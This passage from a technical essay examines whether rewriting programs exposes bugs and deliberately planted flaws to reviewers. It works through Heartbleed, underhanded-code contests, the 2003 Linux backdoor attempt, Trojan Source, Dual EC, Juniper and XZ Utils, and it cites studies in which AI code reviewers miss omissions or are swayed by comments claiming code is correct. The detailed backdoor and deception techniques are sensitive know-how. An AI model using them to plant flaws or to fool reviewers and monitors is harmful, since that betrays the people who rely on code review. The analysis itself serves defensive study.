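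Most rewrites leave this bug as hard to see as before. Renaming gives `(left + right) / 2`, and reordering gives `(high + low) / 2`. Replacing the loop with a function that calls itself keeps the same line, and reformatting changes nothing that matters. Only spelling out the addition exposes the bug:

```java
long sum = (long) low + (long) high;
if (sum > 2147483647L)
    sum = sum - 4294967296L;
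int mid = (int) (sum / 2);
```

A `long` can hold much larger numbers, so the programmer has to write the wraparound explicitly. The new lines behave exactly like the old one in this search, where neither position is negative, but they let a reader see a large positive sum become negative.

Another rewrite is tempting because school algebra makes it look equivalent:

```java
int mid = low + (high - low) / 2;
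```

For the positions above, this gives 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000, which is the right answer. This is one of the repairs that Bloch recommends, so it does not preserve the program's semantics. The two lines agree exactly when the sum of the positions fits into 32 bits.

If a rewriting tool treated this rule as safe, it would put a correct program and an incorrect one in the same family. A robust student would judge both programs the same way, so it would be wrong about one of them. Applying the rule in reverse would introduce the bug into a correct program.

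If the specification limits arrays to fewer than a billion items, the two lines are equivalent and both are correct. Bloch notes that longer arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s. Even the repair he first suggested for C was not guaranteed to work, because the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined.

Other languages have implicit operations that mislead in the same way. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe a change that an AI agent made to Django, the toolkit for building websites. Part of Django had to reject any value other than true or false, and the agent wrote this test for values to reject:

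```python
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

Python treats 1 as equal to `True` and 0 as equal to `False`, so the test also accepts the numbers 1 and 0. For ordinary values, `self.rhs not in (1, 0)` is an equivalent test, and it makes the mistake much easier to see.

### A length check that nobody wrote

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for secure connections. It affected a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still there. The first computer sends some data and a number stating its length, and the second sends back an exact copy. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the specification for this feature, says that the receiver must silently discard a message if the stated length is too large.

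OpenSSL did not check the length. In shortened form, with comments added, the code was:

```c
n2s(p, payload);          /* read the stated length */
pl = p;                   /* the data starts here */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);  /* copy that many bytes into the reply */
```

If an attacker sent four bytes of data but gave the length as 16,000, the server would reply with those four bytes and nearly 16,000 more from the neighbouring part of its memory, which could include passwords and private keys. Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller prepared the repair, which Henson, in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, added to OpenSSL. It includes these lines:

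```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

They add up the space needed for the message's type, length field, data and minimum padding, and stop if the total exceeds the length of the message received.

NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* classifies the root cause as missing code, so the standard rewrites do little to expose it. After reformatting and reordering, the three lines still look harmless. Replacing `memcpy` with a loop shows that the program copies `payload` bytes one at a time, but these lines don't contain the message's true length, so the reviewer has nothing to compare the stated length with.

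Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, explains that neither coverage tools nor mutation testing would reveal a check that is missing from a program. Coverage tools identify existing code that no test has run, and mutation testing alters existing code to see whether the tests fail.

Renaming the variables might have helped. The variable `payload` holds a length, while `pl` holds the position of the data. A reader commenting on an explanation of the bug by Cryptography Engineering (2014) argued that such confusing names make bugs like this hard for reviewers to spot. A name like `length_claimed_by_sender` could prompt a reviewer to ask whether the claimed length was true, though this is only a guess. A tool that substitutes neutral or random names would never produce such a name, because doing so requires tracing where the number came from.

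Heartbleed can involve either type of error. A reviewer makes a requirement error if they have forgotten the rule about discarding messages, and a reading error if they know the rule but assume that the program enforces it somewhere else. In both cases, there is no faulty line for a rewrite to make clearer.

Language models also have trouble detecting omissions in other kinds of text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on summaries of medical consultations. They paired each flawed summary with a version that lacked the flaw and recorded how often a judge gave the flawed one a lower score, where guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

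The judge was better at finding omissions when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the summary. The two methods based on this idea detected 25% and 37% of the summaries with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones. Rewording the judge's instructions or taking several votes brought no useful improvement.

For Heartbleed, the equivalent would be to list every rule in the specification and look for the code that enforces it. This changes how the reviewer uses the specification without rewriting the program. Expert readers can also find omissions without help. Wheeler says a Google security team found Heartbleed while reviewing the source code.

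### A rule that reads plainly in every version

Some wrong programs are perfectly clear. *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* examined the mistakes people made while programming with a chatbot. According to this 2025 study, one participant set the acceptable condition for a string as "1 or 50", when the requirement was the range from 1 to 50. If `n` is the number being checked, the condition could look like any of these:

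```python
n == 1 or n == 50
n == 50 or n == 1
n in (1, 50)
not (n != 1 and n != 50)
```

The last version takes a little longer to read, but none of them hides anything. A reviewer will accept or reject all four, depending on whether they share the participant's misunderstanding or know that 20 is acceptable. Similarly, if a contract requires monthly compound interest and the program adds interest once a year, a reviewer who misunderstands the contract will approve the formula whatever its variables are called.

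The reviewer then misjudges every program in the family the same way, and only new information about the requirement, such as an example showing that the program must accept 20, can help.

### How common each kind of bug is

Omissions are common in released software. Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, classified 668 faults in 12 open-source programs by how programmers had repaired them after release. Code was missing in 64.2% of the faults, wrong in 33.1%, and superfluous in 2.7%.

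Apple's bug belongs to the rarest group in this classification, because fixing it means deleting a line. The binary-search bug belongs to the middle group, and Heartbleed belongs to the largest. In 80 of the 668 faults, as in Heartbleed, the program lacked both an `if` and the statements it should control.

Basso, Moraes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they classified 574 faults in six Java applications (*An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study*). The three most frequent types, which together made up 40% of the total, were missing functionality, a missing `if` with its statements, and a missing function call.

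These figures don't directly measure the share of bugs that rewriting could expose. An omission can leave visible signs in the code. For example, 62 of the omissions that Duraes and colleagues counted involved a variable that the program never set, and a rewrite that spells out starting values might reveal some of these. Both studies also cover older programs, and faults that survive until release may be harder to see than those that reviewers catch earlier.

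AI-written code also has many omissions. Guo and colleagues tested 154 code changes by GPT-5.4, found 101 defective, and classed 76 of those as omissions. Their category is broad, since it includes the Django change, where the faulty test is visible in the code. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 AI-written programs that failed to compile or crashed, and observed that generated code often lacks basic checks on its input or memory use.

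None of this shows how often reviewers misunderstand the requirement. Duraes and colleagues assumed that every specification was correct, and a repair does not reveal what an earlier reviewer had believed. More direct evidence comes from the reasons that five language models gave for rejecting correct programs, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* sorts into types:

| Stated reason for rejecting a correct program | Share |
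|---|---|
| faulty logic | 48.2% |
| failure to meet a requirement that the specification does not contain | 14.1% |
| mistake at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `<=` | 13.2% |
| conflict with a misread specification | 11.7% |

The second and fourth rows are requirement errors and together make up about a quarter of the cases. Most of the alleged logic faults are probably reading errors, while the alleged boundary faults could be either kind. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict, and the table covers only false rejections.

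The best available evidence on false acceptances is the small sample that Crupi and colleagues examined by hand, in which the judge had missed a bug in just over a third of cases. Even some of these bugs may consist of missing code, such as a required null check, which leaves nothing to rewrite.

### A clearer version always exists

One could object that this underestimates rewriting, because every bug has some equivalent version in which it is obvious. This is true of any bug that produces a wrong result, and the proof is short. An incorrect program does the wrong thing on at least one input, so we can add a special case for that input and leave everything else alone. For version 1 of the temperature function, the special case could be:

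```python
if readings == [90, 70, 95] and limit == 80:
    return 1, 1
```

The function already returned one high and one low for these readings, so its behaviour is unchanged. But anybody who knows specification A can now see that the answer should be two high and one low. Even Heartbleed has such a version:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
else
    memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
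```

Both branches copy the data in the same way, so the program behaves as before, but a reader can now see that it copies the data even when the stated length is too large.

However, whoever writes these versions must already have found the bug. The first requires an input on which the program fails, and anyone who has that input and the right answer can tell that the program is incorrect without a reviewer. The second requires the author to think of the missing condition. Adding special cases for random inputs would be no more likely to hit a failure than running random tests, and it would also take up the reviewer's time.

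A version that reveals the bug also would not correct a reviewer who misunderstands the requirement. Suppose the program is checked against specification C, and its special case counts a reading of 80 as low when the limit is 80. A reviewer who wrongly believes that only readings above the limit count as high will find nothing wrong with it.

Guo and colleagues deleted a branch from each of 15 correct code changes, leaving code that still ran. When they told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, exactly what was missing, the share of these faults it caught rose from 7% to 100%. Adding only the heading that introduced this information did not have the same effect, so the information itself made the difference.

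The researchers could provide this information because they had made the deletions themselves. On real code changes, an automatic system had to guess what might be missing. Given those guesses, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective changes but also 86% of the acceptable ones.

The tools that missed Heartbleed faced a similar problem. *Heartbleed and static analysis* (Lippert, 2014) reports that Coverity, a widely used bug-finding tool, could not detect defects of this kind until its makers added a check for them after the bug became public. Another company, GrammaTech, had a method of tracing untrusted data that was too slow to use on everything, but it found the bug when the company applied it to the right part of the code. Wheeler does not count this as a success, because someone who already knows where the bug is doesn't need a tool to find it.

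However, Wheeler also cites a report that CQual++, a free tool that follows data through a whole program, found Heartbleed without any special settings. The report came from an anonymous user after the bug was public, and the user found the tool rather hard to run. Still, the report suggests that a general method can sometimes expose an omission without being tailored to find it.

The rewrites worth using are therefore those that a tool can apply everywhere, without anyone first having to suspect a particular line. Examples are reformatting, deleting unreachable code, making wraparound explicit, and choosing names that record where data came from. No such list of rules can produce every equivalent program.

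These rewrites also take up the reviewer's attention. Bloch's binary search is 17 lines long and contains five additions and subtractions, of which only `low + high` can give a wrong result. Writing out the wraparound for all five would add four harmless passages that look as alarming as the one that reveals the bug. A reviewer might miss the bug or reject correct programs because they look strange, as Luna 6 did when it treated harmless double negatives as errors in the experiment by Daxerer and colleagues.

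## Underhanded code that depends on how it is written

The bugs in Apple's security code and Bloch's binary search were accidents, but underhanded code is deliberately written to look innocent to a reviewer while doing something harmful. Its author can choose among many equivalent ways to write the same harmful program, and will pick one that a reviewer is likely to accept. If the deception depends on the wording, rewriting the program undoes that choice.

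### Contests for innocent-looking code

Most public examples come from programming contests. Shortly before the 2004 US presidential election, Horn (2004), in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, invited programmers to write C code that appears to count votes correctly but doesn't, and said that obviously incorrect code was "not welcome".

Under the rules in *The Obfuscated V contest*, a program had to read a string of characters and count each K as a vote for Kerry, each B for Bush, each N for Nader, and anything else except blanks as "other". It could cheat every time or only on election day, 2 November. Programs that cheated only on election day had to pass a test on 1 November. The judges would then read the code and run the entries that looked most correct. A program won if its totals were wrong, and it earned bonus points if the total number of votes was still right.

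Scott Craver, who had entered that contest, started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005, with beer as the prize (Craver, 2005, *The First Annual Underhanded C Contest*). It ran until 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. One task was to black out part of an image in a way that let somebody recover that part. Under the rules on the contest's *About* page, the code must be as readable and straightforward as possible, and the fault should look like an honest mistake if somebody finds it. One aim, according to the contest's *FAQ*, is to learn which tactics work and what makes them possible.

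These rules exclude code that is plainly hard to read. As Wheeler points out, a reviewer can reject such code for that reason alone.

### Forty programs that miscount votes

Wheeler examined every published Obfuscated V entry except one, which turned out to contain no attack. The contest's explanations were wrong, misleading or incomplete for four entries, including that one. Even someone who knows a program is malicious and has a hint about how it works can struggle to find the fault.

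Five tricks accounted for 25 of the 40 programs:

| Trick | Programs |
|---|---|
| misused macros | 9 |
| characters that look alike | 7 |
| reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a variable | 5 |
| code hidden among comments | 2 |
| `=` in place of `==` | 2 |

A macro is a rule that tells the compiler to replace one piece of text with another before it interprets the program. One entry defined a test for "other" votes and later negated it:

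```c
#define OTHER(v) !BUSH(v) && !KERRY(v) && !NADER(v)

if (!OTHER(input))
```

In C, `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and". The last line seems to ask whether the vote is for one of the three candidates. But the compiler only substitutes text, so it sees this:

```c
if (!!BUSH(input) && !KERRY(input) && !NADER(input))
```

The extra `!` applies only to the first condition, and the test is true only for Bush votes. A pair of brackets in the macro would have prevented this.

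Craver's entry used look-alike characters. The line `total = total+l;` adds the variable `l`, a lowercase L, and not the number 1. The variable held 104 on election day.

Wheeler chose five countermeasures:

- allow macros only where nothing else will do, with capitalised names and full brackets
- forbid names that are easy to confuse with numbers, such as `l` and `O`
- colour comments differently from code, and reformat the program so that no code follows a comment on the same line
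- compile the program with many of GCC's warnings switched on
- run it under AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks each use of memory.

Together, these caught 30 of the 40 programs. GCC should have caught another, but the version Wheeler used missed it. In that program, a loop that appears only to skip blanks also contains the test for Kerry votes. Both lines have the same indentation, as in Apple's bug.

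The countermeasures could not have caught the other nine. Wheeler judged that six of these would make a reviewer suspicious anyway. For example, one had a separate block of code for counting votes on election day, and another began with obviously scrambled commands. The remaining three looked normal.

One of these three had a table showing which counter to increase for each character. A loop appeared to fill the whole table with the value for "other", but it took its length from a smaller table with a similar name. So it filled only the first few entries, and votes for "other" could go to the wrong counter.

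Another program passed its vote totals to a function that treated them as single bytes instead of large numbers, so the function added votes to individual bytes of a total rather than to the whole total.

The last of the three contained this test for Nader votes:

```c
((Vote == 'n') || (Vote == 'n'))
```

One of the letters should have been a capital. Since only capital letters counted under the rules, Nader's votes went to "other".

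### What rewriting alone would expose

Wheeler's countermeasures include bans, warnings and a check on the running program, as well as reformatting. The study does not say how many tricks would become visible if a tool only rewrote the code, but its appendix describes each fault in enough detail for an estimate. By that estimate, five simple rewrites would expose 22 of the 40:

| Trick | Rewrite that exposes it | Programs |
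|---|---|---|
| misused macros | replace each macro with the text it stands for | 9 |
| look-alike characters | rename all variables and constants | 8 |
| code hidden among comments | delete the comments | 2 |
| `=` in place of `==` | write each assignment as a separate statement | 2 |
| misleading indentation | reformat | 1 |

The second row has eight programs instead of Wheeler's seven because one of the five memory faults also depends on an `l` that looks like a 1. Of the other 18 programs, only GCC's warnings or AddressSanitizer would catch nine, and none of these methods would catch the remaining nine.

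The figure of 22 is an inference from Wheeler's descriptions. Nobody has applied these rewrites to the programs and shown the results to reviewers. The figure also depends on which rewrites are on the list. One of Wheeler's own entries leaves out a `break`, the instruction that ends a case in a switch statement, so each vote for "other" also counts for a candidate. If the list included replacing a switch with a chain of ifs, the extra vote would become explicit and the figure would rise to 23.

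Other rewrites could help with the three programs that looked normal. Replacing each table's size with a number would show that the loop stops too early. Wheeler notes that the bad type conversion would be far more obvious if the programmer had to write it out. Simplifying the repeated condition would leave `Vote == 'n'`, which a reader could compare with the rule about capitals. But these rewrites are easy to think of once the faults are known.

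Renaming works well here even if the new names are meaningless. If a tool changes `l` to `v7`, the reader sees `total = total + v7` and can ask what `v7` contains. In Heartbleed, by contrast, a neutral name would not have helped the reader find the missing check.

The contest's judges tended to prefer tricks that these rewrites would not expose. They scored entries out of 10 for creativity, believability and the accuracy of the totals. The average score was 4.6 for the 22 programs that rewriting would expose and 5.8 for the nine that would need a warning or a memory check instead. The groups are small, and the scores do not measure how often the programs fooled a reviewer, especially since the judges knew that every program was meant to cheat.

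Paul Parkanzky's winning entry contains a fault that survives rewriting. The program writes the day of the month as a word into a fixed amount of memory. "Second" is one letter longer than "first" or "third", so on 2 November the text overflows that memory and changes the result. Renaming or reformatting the code does not help the reader, who still has to count the letters and compare them with the space available. GCC can do this arithmetic, and it warned about the line.

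Rewriting a program that has a memory fault can also change what it does. One entry works only because two blocks of data lie next to each other in memory, and Wheeler observes that inserting some unused space between them destroys the attack. Adding an unused variable is a standard semantics-preserving transformation, but here it could make a cheating program count correctly. C does not define what happens when a program overruns a block of memory, so the transformation is not guaranteed to preserve this program's behavior. If a training set copied the label "incorrect" to the new version, the label might not match what that version does on a real machine.

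### The attempt on Linux in 2003

A year before the first contest, somebody tried the `=` trick on the Linux kernel. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the intruder had apparently broken into a server holding a second copy of the kernel's source code. The intruder added these lines to a function called `wait4`:

```c
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
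    retval = -EINVAL;
```

The code appears to return an error if a program with user number 0 calls the function with a particular combination of options. But it uses `=`, which assigns a value, instead of `==`, which compares two values, so it sets the program's user number to 0. That number belongs to the administrator and gives the program complete control of the computer.

Larry McVoy noticed the change before anyone had understood what it did, because it had no record of approval and did not appear in the main copy of the code. When another developer pointed out the trick, McVoy (2003), an experienced programmer, replied in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, "Good eyes, I missed that."

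GCC can warn about an assignment used as a condition, and it caught both of the Obfuscated V programs that relied on one. But an extra pair of brackets marks the assignment as intentional and suppresses the warning. In a reply under the same title, Szepe (2003) noted that the brackets around `current->uid = 0` would have this effect. The line would not compile without them, so they would not have looked out of place.

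Writing the assignment separately would have exposed the attack despite the brackets:

```c
if (options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) {
    current->uid = 0;
    if (current->uid != 0)
        retval = -EINVAL;
}
```

The inner condition can never be true, because the line above it has just set the user number to 0. Deleting the code that can't run leaves:

```c
if (options == (__WCLONE|__WALL))
    current->uid = 0;
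```

All three versions behave the same way, but only the first looks like an error check. A reviewer who knows what user number 0 means would probably reject the last one at once.

### Characters in a different order

In the Linux attack, the reviewer could see every character of the program, but *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) describes a way to show the reviewer one program and give the compiler another.

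Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, covers languages written left to right and right to left, so it includes invisible characters that change the order in which text appears on screen. Compilers generally ignore these characters inside comments and accept them inside strings, the pieces of text a program uses as data. An attacker can put them there to make part of a comment look like code, or code look like a comment.

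In an example from Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the screen shows a comment followed by a security check:

```c
/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

In the file, the order is different:

```c
/* if (isAdmin) { begin admins only */
```

The compiler treats the whole line as a comment. The program therefore has no check and tells every user, "You are an admin."

Another version of the attack hides a `return` statement in what looks like a comment, so that a function stops early. In Boucher and Anderson's example, a function that should take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100 leaves it unchanged. The attack can also make part of a string look like a comment, so that two strings that look identical fail a comparison. Boucher and Anderson demonstrated attacks in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

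A tool that reads the file as the compiler does can expose the false security check by deleting all the comments, because the check disappears with them. Removing an invisible character from a string, however, can change what the program does, so it is safer to replace the character with a visible escape sequence.

Renaming exposes a related trick, in which two functions have names that look the same. One version of `sayHello` has a Latin H and the other a Cyrillic letter of the same shape. If a tool gives every function a new name, the two become visibly different, as long as the tool distinguishes the original names by their characters rather than their appearance.

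With these attacks, a reviewer can correctly judge the program on the screen and still give the student a wrong label for the program in the file. The student receives the file's characters, and the program they encode behaves differently from the displayed one, so the two do not belong to the same variant family. The student may have an advantage because a language model receives character codes rather than shapes on a screen, but Boucher and Anderson also cite work in which attackers used the same invisible characters to mislead language models.

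To see whether anyone had used the technique, Boucher and Anderson searched more than a billion changes submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub in 2021. They found 7,444 changes with suspicious characters, but 98.8% of the results were false alarms. The rest included deliberately hard-to-read code and a test file for a security tool, but no confirmed attack on other people's software.

After the problem was reported, GitHub and the editor Visual Studio Code began to show the invisible characters, GCC added a warning about them, and the Rust compiler began to reject them. The Java team regarded the problem as one for editors to solve. The technique remains a concern for AI coding tools. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that a person may approve a command that differs from the one shown on the screen.

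### Normalising code before review

These cases suggest a general defence, which is to normalise each program (convert it to a standard form) before anyone reviews it. A tool would expand the macros, rename the variables, delete the comments, separate the assignments and lay out the code in a fixed style, so that the attacker no longer chooses the wording the reviewer sees.

Deleting comments also removes some forms of persuasion. In a contest for misleading JavaScript programs, several entries included a comment linking to a well-known programming Q&A site. According to Wheeler, the organiser found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. Moon and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models, which accepted buggy programs more often when the code was labelled correct in a comment.

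Colouring the code is less reliable than rewriting it. Wheeler opened a Python program that exploits the symbol `//`, which starts a comment in several other languages but means division in Python. The editor coloured the text after `//` as code, but Wheeler did not notice.

Normalising can also remove useful evidence. Wheeler found 15 of the 40 voting programs suspicious, in several cases because of their strange macros. Expanding a macro shows what it does but hides how oddly it was written, so a reviewer needs both the original and the normalised code.

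A standard layout can hinder pseudolabel correction when a reviewer's mistakes are randomly distributed across the versions. But an attacker chooses a version deliberately, so the reviewer is likely to do better on almost any version that removes the trick. Renamed copies of the program with the faulty `OTHER` macro would not help, because they would all keep it.

Wheeler acknowledges the study's weaknesses and wrote when announcing it that it is not "the last word". Wheeler chose the countermeasures after looking at the faults, so the success rate of 30 out of 40 does not predict how well they would work on new attacks. Wheeler ran GCC on the programs but did not have time to run AddressSanitizer on all of them, and in some cases only judged what it would find. The programs also come from one small contest with one simple task.

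Wheeler warns that an attacker might target the rewriting tool itself. Developers of code formatters do not usually expect hostile input, so an attacker might exploit a bug to change a program's meaning or keep a trick hidden. One safeguard is to compile the program before and after formatting and check that the results match. This suits changes to layout and comments, which should leave the compiled program the same. Changes to a loop are harder to check this way, because the compiler may translate two equivalent loops differently.

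An attacker who knows the standard form can also normalise the program in advance and keep only the tricks that survive. For this reason, Wheeler suggests keeping the details of some countermeasures secret. But keeping the rewriting rules secret doesn't protect against flaws that don't depend on how the code is written, such as the weaknesses in encryption methods that many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest exploited.

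## Planted flaws that remain in every rewriting

An attacker who expects the reviewer to rewrite the code can plant a flaw that does not depend on how the code is worded. The flaw may be in what the program computes, in a number whose origin nobody can check, or in files that the reviewer never reads.

### A detector that ignored half the scan

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest set a task from nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to confirm that a warhead contains real fissile material before a country destroys it, but a detailed scan would reveal how the weapon works. So a program compares the scan with a reference scan and outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a comparison that normally worked but accepted a fake under conditions the host country could arrange.

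Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries. The winner, by Linus Åkesson, has 66 lines in three files. These lines matter most:

```c
/* match.h */
typedef double float_t;

/* match.c */
#include "match.h"
    return spectral_contrast(t, r, bins) >= threshold;

/* spectral_contrast.c */
#include <math.h>
double spectral_contrast(float_t *a, float_t *b, int length)
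```

In C, `typedef` gives a type another name. Here `match.h` makes `float_t` mean `double`, an 8-byte number. The third file includes `math.h`, part of C's standard library, instead of `match.h`. On most machines, `math.h` defines `float_t` as `float`, a 4-byte number. So `match.c` passes a list of 8-byte numbers, and the comparison function reads each one as two 4-byte numbers.

If the scan has 1,000 values, the function reads 1,000 short numbers and reaches only the middle of the list. Every other number it reads is zero, because the scan values are whole-number counts, and for a whole number below about a million, the second half of its 8 bytes is all zeros. The function also distorts the remaining values. It would read 10 as about 2.6 and 1,000 as about 4.5, so the height of a peak in the scan hardly matters.

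The entry smooths both scans before comparing them, which is normal practice. Åkesson explains that smoothing also keeps the zeros in place, partly because it averages 16 values at a time and dividing by a power of two adds no digits. A country could remove most of the fissile material and add another radioactive source whose peaks fall in the ignored half. One forged scan passed at thresholds up to 0.72, above the 0.6 that the entry's documentation recommends.

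Reformatting the code, changing its loops or renaming its variables would not reveal the flaw. Replacing each type name with the type it stands for would:

```c
/* match.h */
double spectral_contrast(double *a, double *b, int length);

/* spectral_contrast.c */
double spectral_contrast(float *a, float *b, int length)
```

The mismatch between the declaration and the function is now visible. Renaming the types would also expose it if the tool traced each name to its definition, because the tool would rename the contestant's `float_t` and leave the standard library's alone. If the tool instead replaced the word in all three files, the third would contain an undefined name and would not compile.

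Another common rewrite copies a function's body into the place that calls it. A careless tool could repair this program this way, because the copied lines would work directly on the 8-byte numbers and compare the whole scan. If a training set gave the repaired program the original's label, that label would be wrong. The C standard does not define what happens when the types disagree like this, and the entry fails on 32-bit x86 Linux, where `float_t` is an even longer type. An exact variant family therefore exists only for a chosen compiler and machine.

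Rewriting can therefore expose the winning flaw if the tool handles the whole program and its rules cover types. Craver notes that a reader who misses the type confusion will find nothing else suspicious.

Other contestants put the flaw in the arithmetic. About a third of them used NaN ("not a number"), the result a computer gives for calculations such as 0/0. In C, any test of whether NaN is less than or greater than a number gives "false", and these programs treated "false" as a match. Philipp Klenze's entry compares the scans by calculating how probable each count is. The method is realistic, but its formula gives NaN for counts approaching 2,000. Every ordinary rewrite contains the same formula. To find the flaw, a reader has to work out how large the intermediate numbers become.

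### Flaws for specialists

The Underhanded Crypto Contest asked for encryption software with hidden weaknesses. *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest* (Caudill, 2015) says the organisers wanted to show researchers, developers and reviewers how people can introduce such flaws, and hoped this would also help them detect the flaws. The first contest, in 2014, drew 16 entries.

Gaëtan Leurent's entry, the runner-up, implements a method for proving one's identity without revealing a secret. The method has to count the 1s in binary numbers. According to the Underhanded Crypto Contest's slides, Leurent's supposedly improved counting function returns 0 for any number with exactly 63 1s. If the numbers are 64 bits long, only 64 of the roughly 18 billion billion possible values trigger the fault, so random tests would practically never find it, but somebody who knows about it can break the system.

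Every equivalent version returns the same wrong count, and only someone who already knew about the fault would add a line that singles out the 63-bit case.

Hornby's *Second Underhanded Crypto Contest* describes Scott Arciszewski's winning login program from a second contest, held in 2015. Websites often reject an unknown username faster than a wrong password, which lets an attacker find out which usernames exist. The program appears to fix this by checking the password even when the username is unknown, comparing it with a random one. But it generates the random password with `rand()`, and the website reveals some earlier `rand()` values in its web addresses, which an attacker can use to predict later ones.

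The Underhanded Crypto Contest results slides describe a second trick. For a known username, the login function returns the user's number or "false". For an unknown username with the right "random" password, it returns "true". The program is in PHP, which treats "true" as equal to 1, and user number 1 is the administrator.

Rewriting could expose this second trick. Deleting the comment "Returns false" and spelling out the comparison would show that an unknown user can become the administrator. But every version still calls `rand()`. A reviewer who knows the program uses `rand()` but thinks it is good enough for passwords makes a requirement error, which no rewrite will correct.

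In the other category, contestants had to alter GnuPG, a program for encrypting and signing messages, so that it leaked the user's private key. GnuPG draws a secret random number for each signature, and if the number is too large, it redraws only the first 32 bits. Joseph Birr-Pixton's winning change seems to improve security by erasing the number after use. It also erases the number before a redraw, so the new one has 32 random bits followed by zeros. An attacker can try all 4.3 billion possibilities and work out the private key.

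Writing out each pass of GnuPG's loop in sequence might help the reviewer, because it would show the erased number carrying over into the redraw. But the reviewer would still have to know that a partly predictable number exposes the key. Wheeler concludes that specialists must review cryptographic software in depth.

### Two constants and a secret multiplier

Encryption also needs unpredictable numbers. A computer usually collects a little true randomness and uses a generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate every number that follows. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a generator called Dual EC. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the generator's history and explains its back door.

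Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which here is a very large but finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation. There is a rule for adding points, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. Multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. If s is the secret state and x( ) stands for a point's first coordinate, then

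output = x(sQ), with the first 16 bits removed

next state = x(sP).

Suppose an attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ. The attacker sees one output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. From there the attacker can predict later numbers, including secret keys.

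Whoever chose P and Q could therefore have kept the secret needed to attack the generator. In a 2004 e-mail, Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, wrote that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key, which is the secret an attacker needs. Johnson added that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked the idea of generating Q in a way that would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret. Two Microsoft researchers announced the possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept Dual EC in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

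The multiplier d for the standard points is still not publicly known. To test the attack, researchers including Bernstein replaced P and Q in four software libraries with points whose multiplier they knew. In one library, a small cluster of computers recovered the state in under three seconds.

No rewriting of the code can show whether Dual EC is safe. Renaming, reordering and restructuring all leave Q the same, and Q looks like any other long number. The earlier argument that every bug is obvious in some equivalent version also fails. An equivalent program could have d written into it, but a suitable d exists for every possible Q on this curve, including one chosen honestly. Whether the program is safe depends on whether anybody knows d, which is a fact outside the program. The theorem that equivalent programs share a correctness label doesn't cover the requirement that nobody knows d, because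 it applies only to specifications about behaviour.

An intruder used this weakness against Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened from old versions of Juniper's software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. Juniper used Dual EC with its own Q. In 2012 somebody changed Q in Juniper's source code, along with the expected answer in a built-in test, and Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. The new output looked as random as the old, so no test of the output could have revealed the change.

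Juniper's software also contained a second fault. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers added it in 2008, but Juniper has not explained how it came about, so it is unclear whether it was an accident. The software was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through another generator, which would have blocked the attack. The researchers reconstructed the code, here shortened:

```c
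index = 0;
if (!one_stage_rng())
    prng_reseed();
for (; index <= 31; index += 8) {
    /* run the second generator */
}
```

Although the loop seems to run four times, it does not run at all after the call to `prng_reseed`, which also uses `index` and sets it to 32. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this function missed it until somebody else pointed it out. Copying the body of `prng_reseed` into the function would put `index = 32` shortly before a loop that needs `index` to be 31 or less.

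That rewrite would have helped a reviewer find the fault in the loop, but not the intruder's new Q. To catch the new Q, someone would have to compare it with a trusted record of the original. Even the original Q is open to doubt, because Juniper has never explained how it generated that value.

### A back door in the test files

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found a back door in XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools that many Linux systems use. He had noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years, become one of its maintainers, and released the two affected versions.

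The attacker hid the harmful code in files disguised as test data. Tests of a compression tool use damaged and unusual files, so a few more unreadable ones attracted no attention. When somebody built the software, a script extracted the code from these files and added it to the XZ library. The line that started this process was in the release archives but not in the project's public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the library, so the attacker could have run commands on those systems without a valid login.

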